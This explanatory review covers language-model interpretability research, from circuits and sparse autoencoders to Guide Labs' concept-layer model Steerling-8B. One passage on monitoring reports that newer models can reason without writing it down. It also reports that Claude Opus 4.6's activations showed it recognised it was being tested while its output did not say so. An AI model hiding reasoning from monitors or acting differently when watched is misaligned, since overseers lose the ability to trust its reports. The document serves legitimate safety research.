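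Queloz and Beckmann warn against two mistakes in interpreting a model's internals. One is to assume that a model doesn't understand a problem because a circuit known to work well is inactive, when another circuit may be solving it. The other is to treat a crude rule found in the model as proof that it has no understanding. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's rough estimate of 36 + 59 would be a poor way to add by itself, but it gives the right answer when combined with the sum's last digit.

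They propose trusting an answer to the extent that it comes from "sound circuitry", meaning parts of the model that reflect the relevant structure of the subject. These parts must also respond correctly to the case and control the answer. A model can fail because it lacks such circuitry or because other mechanisms overrule it. In one study of matching brackets, language models made mistakes because less reliable mechanisms overrode reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from almost zero to nearly 100%.

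The later paper is more favourable to parallel mechanisms than the first, which was by the same authors. The first paper argues that a model whose understanding is buried among shallow rules can't earn the trust that people give to more orderly minds. The later paper says that parallel mechanisms can also make a model more robust and accurate.

Queloz and Beckmann acknowledge that people's brains also do many things in parallel, but reply that people's abilities still go together reliably enough for everyday purposes. Although this is an advantage of human-like systems, it comes from coordination between abilities, which a system could achieve by nonhuman means. Such coordination also helps only if someone can check for it. Users can't inspect the circuits of a leading model, so they have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether irrelevant changes in wording alter its answers.

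### Generality, intervention and compactness

If a system doesn't have to work as people do, something else has to distinguish understanding from memorisation and luck. Millière and Rathkopf propose generality, meaning that a competent system has a strategy that works across a wide range of cases, including new ones. Any claim of generality has to state that range, because no one's competence is unlimited. Few people, for example, can multiply nine-digit numbers in their heads. Generality is also hard to establish from scores alone.

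Interventions can help show whether a system has grasped a task. If it has, its answer should change in the right way when something relevant is altered, and otherwise stay the same. Queloz and Beckmann describe a version of GPT-2 that reliably classified film reviews as positive or negative, but relied partly on the names of actors who tended to appear in good or bad reviews. Replacing a name often reversed the classification, although the opinion in the review stayed the same. In the pre-eclampsia experiment, by contrast, the model produced a sensible question about the next most likely diagnosis when its main one was removed.

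Interventions inside a model can mislead researchers when other components can take over the function of the one they disable. GPT-2 Small completes "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", using attention heads that copy the name. If researchers switch off one of these heads, others in later layers compensate, so someone who removed only that head might conclude that it did nothing.

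Compactness is the third criterion. A mechanism that covers many cases with few parts has probably captured something the cases have in common. Beckmann and Queloz report that small networks typically become simpler inside when they switch from memorising sums to calculating them.

But a short description isn't always an insight. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, compare Kepler, who reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws, with a stenographer who copies the same observations in shorthand. Both shorten the record, but only Kepler's laws can predict where a planet will be next. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compactness is a by-product of understanding, because a system doesn't need to store what it can predict. Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) similarly says that understanding something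 requires an internal model from which the system can derive its properties, and notes that a system may compress noise.

Queloz and Beckmann also suggest that people prefer a few simple principles partly for social reasons. People have to show others that they understand something, and they have to teach it in a reasonable time. A model trained only to predict accurately has neither need, so it could develop what Queloz and Beckmann call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complicated for people to follow.

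This makes compactness the least important of the three criteria. A sprawling mechanism might well amount to understanding if it worked throughout its range and responded correctly to interventions, whereas a compact one that failed on new cases wouldn't. But people would find the sprawling mechanism much harder to check.

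## Reading a finished model and building one to be read

Researchers take two approaches to making a model's mechanisms easier to check. In post-hoc interpretability, they try to work out how a model that was trained in the ordinary way computes its answers. Others try to build models that are interpretable by design, with an architecture or training method that lets people read specified parts of the computation directly.

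Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs, that ordinary training rewards a model only for predicting text. Nothing in that training pushes the model to divide its activity into units that match human ideas, or to respond sensibly when part of an input is missing. Researchers who use post-hoc tools assume that this kind of structure exists and try to recover it. Sometimes it does exist, as in the small network that adds by rotation, but the tools can also produce convincing results when it doesn't.

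### Where post-hoc tools mislead

Probes show only what information is present in a model's activations. Madsen and colleagues cite studies in which probes recovered linguistic properties with high accuracy even from randomised representations. A random network scrambles its input but doesn't destroy the information in it, so a trained classifier can often still find the property. Other probes detected information that came from the token embeddings and that the model never used.

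Some tools estimate which words in the input affected the model's output. One kind uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an input changes very slightly. Suppose a model's score for a film review rises by 1 with each compliment but never goes above 3. In a review with five compliments, a tiny change to any of them leaves the score at 3, so every gradient is zero, although removing all five would lower the score to 0. Another kind replaces a word and measures how much the output changes. If the replacement is a blank that never appeared in training, the result may only show how the model reacts to unfamiliar input.

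A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to describe a model's activations as a combination of a few features. It expands the activations x into a much longer list f, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from f. In a common version, training minimises

(error in rebuilding x)² + λ × (sum of the entries in f)

where λ sets the penalty for using more features. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet came from an autoencoder. But neither term in the formula refers to the model's answers, so the features needn't be the units the model computes with. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and others in which autoencoders with different random seeds found different sets of features. Random autoencoders also matched fully trained ones on some standard tests, including one that involved editing the model's activity. Steering with the bridge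 feature did change what Claude wrote, but that doesn't make it the only or best way to divide up the model's activity.

To trace addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers built a substitute model using a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to any later layer. They also asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their map showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which helped activate features for Austin.

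A map like this can also leave out steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the tool on a small network of logical operations whose true mechanism is known. The transcoder represented a computation of several successive steps as a sum of single steps, and still matched the network's behaviour. In the Dallas example, this error would connect Dallas directly to Austin, making a two-step inference look like a memorised fact. The usual penalties on active features can encourage this, presumably because skipping a step uses fewer features. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, but single-layer transcoders sometimes gave a very different circuit from cross-layer ones for the same behaviour.

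Changing parts of the model gives better evidence about causes. However, Gao, Meng and colleagues note in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) that such experiments produce very detailed findings that are hard to combine into an account of the model's overall behaviour. The findings may also not apply to the next version of the model, because two models with the same accuracy can have different mechanisms. Madsen and colleagues want to choose the concepts used in explanations before training, so that every version uses the same list.

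### Five conditions for an interpretable model

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training ensures that certain explanations of its output meet five conditions. One design that can meet them computes each logit as a sum:

logit = contributions of the named concepts + remainder

Suppose the logit for the word "goal" is 5. The concept "sports" contributes 3, "competition" contributes 1.2 and the remainder is 0.8.

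The explanation must use variables that are part of the computation, a condition the paper calls nativeness. The 3 from "sports" qualifies because the model adds it to get the logit. A probe that detects sports in the activations doesn't qualify, because the model would give the same answer without the probe.

The explanation must also predict the effect of an intervention before anyone makes it. Removing the contribution from "sports" should lower the logit by 3. In a plain sum it does so exactly, but the definition also covers designs in which the prediction is approximate:

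|actual change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

where ξ is an error that the researchers have agreed to tolerate.

Interventions have to resemble what the model encountered in training. A model trained to fill in masked words has processed many inputs with masks, so masking "referee" is a fair way to test how much that word matters. Changes to concepts likewise have to stay within the range that occurs in normal use. The steering experiment with the bridge feature went far beyond that range, so it would not qualify.

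Labels must accurately describe what the variables encode. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The sum would still predict exactly what happens when someone removes the variable, but a person who relied on the label wouldn't notice that gender had affected the answer. This problem is called concept leakage.

Finally, the named variables must account for at least a stated share of the output, and the model must report the remainder. In the example they account for 4.2 of 5, or 84%, which would meet an 80% threshold but not a 90% one.

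Engineers can guarantee some of these conditions through the architecture. If the last step is a sum of concepts, the concepts are part of the computation, and each concept's contribution predicts the effect of removing it. No architecture can guarantee that the labels are accurate, so researchers have to check them.

Madsen and colleagues claim only that a model can let people reliably answer particular questions about its output, not that people can understand the whole model. Their language model, Steerling-8B, has a layer of concepts between an otherwise opaque transformer and the logits. The logits are a sum of the concepts' contributions, which shows how the concepts affect the next word but not how the transformer computed the concepts.

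### Families of design

Gao and colleagues count a design as intrinsically interpretable if its readable parts lie on the path from input to output, so that changing them changes the answer. They group such designs under five principles:

- Functional transparency uses operations that people can follow mathematically, such as a sum of curves that each depend on one input.
- Concept alignment makes internal variables correspond to ideas people already have, often by passing the prediction through a layer of named concepts.
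- Representational decomposability keeps different kinds of information apart, as in Backpack language models, which store several possible senses of each word and predict from a weighted sum of them.
- Explicit modularisation divides the model into separate parts and has a router choose which ones process each input, as in mixture-of-experts models.
- Latent sparsity induction trains an otherwise standard network to use few of its connections or units at a time, so that small circuits can form for particular tasks.

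These principles overlap, and none makes a model fully readable. In a mixture-of-experts model, people can see which experts processed a word, but each expert is a neural network that may be just as hard to understand. Many concept models have a side channel for information that the named concepts miss. Gao and colleagues still count these models as intrinsically interpretable, but say they give up some fidelity for capability.

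### Softmax linear units

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic tried to make the neurons of a language model easier to read. Elhage, Hume and colleagues describe the method in *Softmax Linear Units*. They replaced the function that an MLP applies to its neurons with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax covers all the neurons in the layer, so they compete with one another. Take a layer with four neurons, in which one feature activates a single neuron and another spreads across all four:

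| | Before | After | Overall strength (length of the list as a vector) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature on one neuron | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.8, 0, 0, 0 | Falls from 4 to 3.8 |
| Feature across four neurons | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Falls from 4 to 1 |

The function leaves the first feature almost unchanged and weakens the second, which makes the model more likely to give each feature its own neuron. In a model with this function, researchers could suggest what about 60% of neurons responded to after a quick look at the texts that activated them, compared with about 35% in an ordinary model.

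But the function also made the models worse at predicting text. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a step that rescales the layer's activity. Rescaling can also strengthen features that the function has just weakened, so a feature spread across many neurons can still affect the output. They suspected that many important features had survived in this form and might be even harder to study than in an ordinary model. Someone who read only the clear neurons could easily have thought they had seen most of the computation. Guide Labs' requirement to report the remainder guards against this mistake.

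### Whether ordinary neurons are already readable

Special architectures are less attractive if people can read ordinary models. Many researchers stopped studying single neurons because of superposition and used autoencoders or transcoders to look for clearer features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this switch was necessary.

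They looked for the smallest circuit with which Llama 3.1 8B could match verbs to subjects, as in "The parents are". They scored the model by how much higher it rated the right verb than the wrong one, then ablated everything outside a proposed circuit. The circuit's faithfulness is

(score with only the circuit − score with everything ablated) ÷ (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

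so a circuit that does the whole job scores 1. They also did the reverse, ablating the circuit and keeping the rest, which should give a score near 0. About 200 neurons came close to the ideal on both tests, out of roughly 459,000 in the model. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they measured an MLP's output after it had shrunk its neuron activations back to the size of the residual stream, a step that mixes the neurons together. Measuring the neurons before this step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's importance closed the rest of the gap.

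Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment on Llama. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions made sense. These fell into groups such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. For most of a set of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

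These interventions support the two-step account of the Dallas question without relying on a transcoder. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working with Anthropic, suggest that researchers misjudged neurons by looking only at what activates them. One neuron in Llama responds to two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

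A neuron is always part of the model's computation, so it meets Guide Labs' first condition, but its label can still be wrong. The automatic description of the John neuron, for example, doesn't mention the name. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less accurately than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

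In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata goes further and argues that researchers were wrong to blame superposition for unreadable neurons. They had found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. Cammarata reports that at least 99% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret when the model has later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Engineers had introduced these changes to help deep networks learn, so the gain in readability was accidental. Cammarata calls the wider argument a working hypothesis.

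*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), the technical companion to the essay, presents neurons in language models as sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. In one test on a mixture-of-experts model, keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts for each token raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the rise in loss within the same limit. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token. So even if every neuron has a clear meaning, a full account of one prediction gets longer as models grow.

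### From complete explanations to descriptions in words

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain models completely, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these work together, but this proved difficult. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

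Lindsey's more urgent reason is that developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, but newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Anthropic therefore wants tools that inspect activations directly, and Lindsey reports good progress with tools that translate them into text. The company already uses such tools for monitoring, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

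Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It starts from two copies of the model under study. The first learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the second learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so descriptions that leave out something important tend to score worse.

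Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method to look for problems. It found cases in which the model's activity indicated that it was being tested, although its output didn't mention this. Auditors who read only the output would have missed these cases.

But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so a description might include false details and still allow a good reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't check the descriptions against what the model represented about being tested, so they used indirect checks. The descriptions mentioned testing more often for tests than for ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic.

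Other tools for reading activations also have technical problems. The Jacobian lens identifies concepts in a model's middle layers by averaging measurements from many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions are noisy enough to spoil the average, and that discarding the worst groups of measurements gives better results.

Developers can apply this method to a model they have already trained, but the written description isn't part of the computation that produces the answer, so it doesn't make the model inherently interpretable in Guide Labs' sense. To make named concepts part of the computation, developers have to train the model to use them, and Madsen and colleagues think this works best from the start of training.

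## Language models that predict through named concepts

The first models to predict through a layer of named concepts, called a concept layer, were classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of labels. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, also uses a concept layer.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck in 2020. In a classifier with such a bottleneck, one network scores the input on each concept in a fixed list, and a second network predicts the label from those scores alone. In a bird classifier, for example, the first network might give a photo 0.9 for "red breast" and 0.1 for "webbed feet", and the second might then predict "robin". If the second network just computes a weighted sum, anyone can see how much each concept contributed to the prediction. If the first network misses the red breast, a person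 can also correct that score by hand and get a new prediction.

The second network can use only the concepts on the list. If two species differ only in their tails, and the list doesn't include tails, the network can't tell them apart. Gao and colleagues note that concept bottlenecks often lose accuracy for this reason.

A classifier can get around the limit through leakage, in which a concept's activation carries information beyond what its name describes. This can happen when the two networks train together. Suppose both species have red breasts, so both should score 1 for that concept. The first network could instead learn to give 0.95 to the species with a forked tail and 0.85 to the other, and the second network could learn to use the difference. The classifier becomes more accurate, and its scores still look like sensible judgements about red breasts. But correcting a score to 1 also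 erases the information about the tail, which can make the prediction worse.

To prevent this, Koh and colleagues trained the second network on the true concept labels, which don't contain such differences, so it couldn't learn to use them. The drawback is that the second network must later work with the first network's imperfect scores, which it wasn't trained on.

Later designs with a side channel have less need for leakage, but they might predict from the side channel instead of the concepts. In 2025, Sun and colleagues brought this design to language models with CB-LLM. It removes information about the concepts from the side channel through adversarial training, in which two parts of a system train against each other. Its concepts came from particular datasets. For news stories, they were categories such as sport, business and technology, which are far too few to describe text in general.

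### A library of 33,732 concepts

Guide Labs needed concept labels for more than a trillion tokens of varied text. No suitable list existed, so the company built one with a pipeline called Atlas, which Madsen and colleagues describe.

The researchers split 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, into 44 million short chunks. The language model Mistral-Small-3.1 then tagged each chunk with 10 to 15 phrases about its subject, purpose and tone. This produced 14 million different tags, many of which meant nearly the same thing, so a clustering program sorted them into 80,000 groups. One group might contain "missing pet", "missing pet incident" and "missing dog".

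The researchers discarded about 17,000 groups whose tags didn't fit together well. Mistral wrote a short name and a one-sentence description for each remaining group, and the researchers merged near-duplicates. The final library has 33,732 concepts. About 38% concern science, 15% technology and 8% medicine, which reflects the mix of documents. A few describe tone or refer to demographic groups.

Finally, they trained a smaller model to recognise the concepts and used it to label all 11 billion chunks of Steerling's training text. These labels fit less well than the earlier ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means a concept is moderately present in a chunk, Mistral rated its own tags 3.62 on average, the library concepts 3.50 and the smaller model's labels 2.94. Steerling was trained on the smaller model's labels, so the concepts it learned may be looser than their descriptions suggest.

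A language model can also invent a plausible name for a group of tags that means nothing to people. To check for this, Madsen and colleagues listed the words that were unusually common in each concept's chunks, using the ratio

lift = frequency of the word in the concept's chunks ÷ its frequency in all chunks

Nine people saw these word lists for 100 concepts, without the names, and tried to name each concept. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses, and rated 27% as borderline and 17% as incoherent.

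Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names that other participants had written averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar but different concepts scored 2.72 or 2.08, so the raters weren't approving every plausible name.

This is good evidence that Atlas can name a group of texts as well as people can, although it covers only a tiny sample of the library. It doesn't show that the names describe what Steerling computes, because the researchers fixed the names before training the model, and the participants judged words from the training text, not the model's activations.

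### From concepts to a logit

Steerling's backbone is a 32-layer transformer. It writes by diffusion, which means that it starts with a block of 64 masked positions and fills them in one at a time, beginning with the one it can predict most confidently. For each position, the last layer produces a hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model would turn this list straight into logits. Steerling first splits it into three parts:

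hidden state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

Each named concept has a direction, a list of 4,096 numbers that the model learns in training. The concept layer computes an activation between 0 and 1 for every concept, multiplies each direction by its activation and adds up the results. The finished model uses only the 32 most active named concepts at each position. The second part works the same way, with 101,196 unlabeled concepts, up to 128 of which can be active. The residual is what remains of the hidden state after subtracting both parts.

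To get a token's logit, the model multiplies the hidden state entry by entry with a list of weights for that token and adds up the products. This step is linear, so the three parts can go through it separately:

logit = contribution of named concepts + contribution of unnamed concepts + contribution of residual

Each concept contributes its activation times its weight for a token to that token's logit. The weight depends on how strongly the concept's direction favours the token. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version that had no residual, so the concepts accounted for the whole logit.

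Here is an example with invented numbers. The text is "She took two tablets for her", the token is "headache", and only three named concepts are active:

| Part | Activation | Weight for "headache" | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pain relief" | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| "Medicine doses" | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| "Computer hardware" | 0.1 | −2.0 | −0.2 |
| Unnamed concepts | | | 1.5 |
| Residual | | | 0.4 |
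| **Total** | | | **6.5** |

Switching off "pain relief" means setting its activation to 0 and leaving everything else unchanged. This lowers the logit for "headache" by 3.6, to 2.9. If the only other possible token is "students", with a logit of 4.0 that doesn't depend on "pain relief", the probability of "headache" falls from 92% to 25%.

The three parts add up exactly to the hidden state, but that doesn't show that the concepts contribute to the model's predictions. The residual is whatever the concepts leave over, so the sum would be exact even if every concept were useless and the predictions depended almost entirely on the residual. Whether the concepts contribute depends on how the model is trained.

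### Four losses and a supply of true concepts

Steerling's main training run minimises the sum of four losses. The first is the usual error in predicting masked tokens, which keeps the model good at writing text. This loss alone would not train the model to connect a concept's activation with the concept's name.

The concept loss makes that connection by comparing the activations with the Atlas labels. A label says that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk but not at which word. The model therefore combines the activations a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

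chunk score = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃)…

If a chunk has three tokens with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, its score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.93. One strong activation is enough to give the chunk a high score, so the model can learn on its own which words express the concept.

The reconstruction loss keeps the residual from dominating by training the unnamed concepts to reproduce whatever the true named concepts leave out of the hidden state. Training also randomly removes the residual, 10% of the time at first and 30% later, to reduce the model's dependence on it.

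The independence loss penalises correlations between the named and unnamed parts. Without it, an unnamed concept could duplicate "pain relief". The named concept would then account for only part of the prediction of "headache", and switching it off would leave the duplicate working.

To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues adapted Koh's remedy. Early in training, the model predicts from the Atlas labels for the named concepts instead of from its own activations. Each label is 0 or 1, so it can't carry hidden information the way the difference between activations of 0.95 and 0.85 could. The model uses the labels every time at first, and half the time by the middle of the main training run. This share falls to zero in a further stage of training on 150 billion tokens, because the model won't have labels when people use it.

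It matters when the share falls to zero. In trials with a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, the researchers let this happen during the main run. The model predicted text just as well, but its concepts matched their names much less closely, scoring about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7.

The schedule doesn't rule out leakage in the finished model. Once the true concepts are gone, the prediction loss can again push extra information into the activations. None of the paper's four interpretability metrics tests for this directly.

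### What the four metrics show

Madsen and colleagues measured the model after the main run, after the further stage and after a final stage that trained it to follow instructions:

| Metric | What it measures | Main run | Further stage | Instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | Errors in detecting labelled concepts | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | Overlap between named and unnamed parts | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
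| Concept contribution (higher is better) | Share of the logit that comes from named and unnamed concepts | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Concept alignment (higher is better) | Fit between a concept's name and the tokens it favours most, from 1 to 5 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The low concept loss is weak evidence that the model detects concepts well, because it is averaged over all 33,732 concepts and a typical chunk contains only about eight. A program that gave every concept the same tiny probability would also score about 0.002. Better evidence comes from Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), which reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting named concepts. This means that if one text contains a concept and another doesn't, the model gives the first a higher score for that concept about 96% of the time.

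A language model scored concept alignment by comparing each concept's name and description with the tokens whose logits the concept raises most. A score of 4 means most of the tokens fit. The main run did not directly train the evaluated model to match names with tokens, so the match came from learning to detect concepts and predict text together.

Instruction training increased the overlap between named and unnamed concepts beyond its level after the main training run. Their contributions are therefore harder to separate in the version that answers questions than in the version that only continues text.

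Madsen and colleagues also trained many smaller models with concept layers, some using diffusion and others ordinary next-token prediction. All four metrics improved as training compute increased. Larger models were better at detecting concepts and keeping the two parts separate, while more training text mainly improved concept alignment. They conclude that these models become easier to understand as they grow.

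Steerling fits that trend only partly. Curves based on the smaller models' compute predicted a concept contribution of 0.915 and an alignment of 3.87, both slightly higher than Steerling's values after the further stage. Its independence loss of 1.55 was better than the 2.16 predicted from compute alone, but worse than the 0.62 predicted from model size and amount of text. The improvement among small models is clearer than any forecast for models much larger than Steerling.

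### How much runs through named concepts

The published results don't show how much of a prediction comes from named concepts. The concept contribution counts named and unnamed concepts together:

(|named| + |unnamed|) ÷ (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

The vertical bars mean that negative contributions count as positive. In the example above, the named concepts contribute 4.6, the unnamed ones 1.5 and the residual 0.4, so the concept contribution is 6.1 ÷ 6.5, or 94%. It would also be 94% if the named concepts contributed only 0.5 and the unnamed ones 5.6. Steerling's 89% after instruction training therefore means that about 11% comes from the residual, but the 89% could be divided in any way between named and unnamed concepts. The release announcement's figure of over 84% has the same limitation.

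The model's predictions seem to depend considerably on the unnamed concepts. Training assigns them everything in the hidden state that the Atlas labels miss, and four times as many unnamed concepts as named ones can be active at once. In a trial with a smaller model, Madsen and colleagues stored the unnamed concepts' directions in a compressed form to save memory. The concept contribution fell from about 0.90 to 0.80, although the named concepts were unchanged.

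Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* interprets the unnamed concepts by looking at the tokens whose probability each one raises most. This interpretation is post hoc, so a label could miss part of what a concept does, as automatic descriptions of neurons can.

The residual seems to matter more during training than afterwards. Guide Labs reports that removing it from the trained model had little effect on several benchmarks. But a smaller model that the researchers trained without a residual from the start scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, compared with 36% for a similar model with one. The finished Steerling may work without the residual because training often blanked it out.

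A forum comment on the release, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The named concepts do affect the logits, because the model adds in their contributions. But those contributions might be small, or leakage might make them carry information other than what their names suggest.

### Steering with concepts

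If concepts are part of the computation, people should be able to control the output by changing them. To amplify a concept, Madsen and colleagues add its direction to the hidden state at each masked position, in every layer from a chosen depth onwards. The change passes through the rest of the transformer before reaching the concept layer, so its effect is harder to predict than in the worked example.

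They tested this with 72 randomly chosen concepts. Another language model rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept, and from 0 to 2 for the quality of the writing. The combined score is the harmonic mean

2 ÷ (1/concept score + 1/quality score)

which is low if either score is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the main run, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
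| After the main run, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After the main run, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After the further stage, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering made the model express the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but it also made the writing worse. Even after further training, steering only about matched the combined score that prompting had achieved with the earlier model.

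After the main run, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added the corresponding directions. These were mainly less common concepts. Madsen and colleagues attribute both this failure and the loss of quality to the model never having encountered such changes in training.

They therefore added four short phases of steering practice to the further stage. In these phases they inserted a concept's direction and trained the model to activate the concept and give more probability to words typical of it. In a shorter comparison run, this practice raised the combined score from 1.09 to 1.19, mostly by improving the writing. So building concepts into the computation was not enough to make the model respond well when someone changed them.

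People can also suppress a concept. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* describes deleting a concept's contribution at the concept layer, as in the worked example. A concept raises some logits and lowers others, so subtracting its direction more strongly can make unrelated words more likely. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, this happened to words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Their final method therefore reduces only the logits that the concept would raise.

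### Tests by other researchers

An early outside test of steering had poor results. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, asked Steerling to read descriptions of patients and spot medical hazards, such as drug interactions and emergencies in pregnancy. A doctor wrote 132 cases with a hazard, and the model missed 85. For each case, the researchers picked the 20 concepts most closely associated with that kind of hazard and set their activations to different levels.

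| Change | Missed hazards corrected (of 85) | Correct detections lost (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 | 25 |
| Hazard concepts set to high values seen in correct detections | 19 | 24 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 | 29 |

Changing relevant concepts worked no better than changing random ones. Basu and colleagues suggest that this is because the concepts contribute almost nothing, and point out that 99.92% of their activations were below 0.01. But the design would produce roughly that figure anyway, because only 32 of 33,732 concepts can be active, which leaves about 99.9% inactive.

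The test was also difficult for the model. Basu and colleagues describe its concepts as medical, but only about 8% of its concept library concerns medicine. They probably used the version released in February 2026, which was trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Before any steering, the model flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases among the study's 400 cases, so it could barely tell them apart. Still, the result suggests that people may not be able to correct a model's mistakes by editing concepts whose names sound relevant. Testing the instruction-trained version would give better evidence of whether the method can work.

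*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) studied how Steerling's behaviour changed when researchers added examples that favoured taking action to its prompt. The model became more overconfident in its answers to questions such as what to do about a headache and tiredness. The concepts whose contributions changed most were about procedures and general reasoning, not medicine. This suggests that the examples mainly changed the manner of the answers, but showing that those concepts caused the overconfidence would require intervening on them.

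### What stays hidden

The concept layer makes up about 4% of Steerling's parameters. Most of the rest is an ordinary transformer with 32 layers, and the concept layer doesn't show how those layers computed an activation of 0.9 for "pain relief". Attention can also carry information from one token to another without any named concept representing it.

Ismail and colleagues describe a way to trace a concept back to words in the prompt. They start with a mask's embedding, gradually change it to a word's embedding, and add up the effects on the concept's activation. This might show that "tablets" did more than "two" to activate "pain relief". The method identifies the words that mattered but not the steps that connected them to the concept.

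Steerling can also retrieve passages from its training text that resemble what it has written. The release announcement describes these as the training data that drove the output. But according to the later paper, the search finds passages that the model represents in a similar way, which may not have influenced the output.

The concepts are also unsuited to explaining how the model does many tasks, because most Atlas concepts describe what a text is about. If Steerling completed "36+59=", a concept such as "addition" might explain why it wrote a number, but probably not why it wrote 95 instead of 94. The model could be carrying a one, rotating points on circles or combining a rough estimate with a last digit, and its active concepts might be the same in each case. To find out which method it used, researchers would have to trace circuits in the transformer, as they do with any other language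 model.

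## Transformers trained with almost all weights at zero

Steerling's concept layer shows which concepts lead to a word, but not how the transformer beneath it computes them. Researchers at OpenAI tried to make the transformer itself easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models in which almost every weight is zero, so that a person can follow the few connections that remain. (The first author is Leo Gao, not the Gao whose survey groups interpretable designs under five principles.)

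### Keeping only the largest weights

The models resemble GPT-2, and most have eight layers. They learned to predict Python code, which OpenAI had generated with versions of GPT-4. Training adjusts the weights in small steps. After each step, the researchers kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept every weight at first, then gradually lowered the share they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains. A weight at zero can return if the next step makes its absolute value larger than that of a weight in use.

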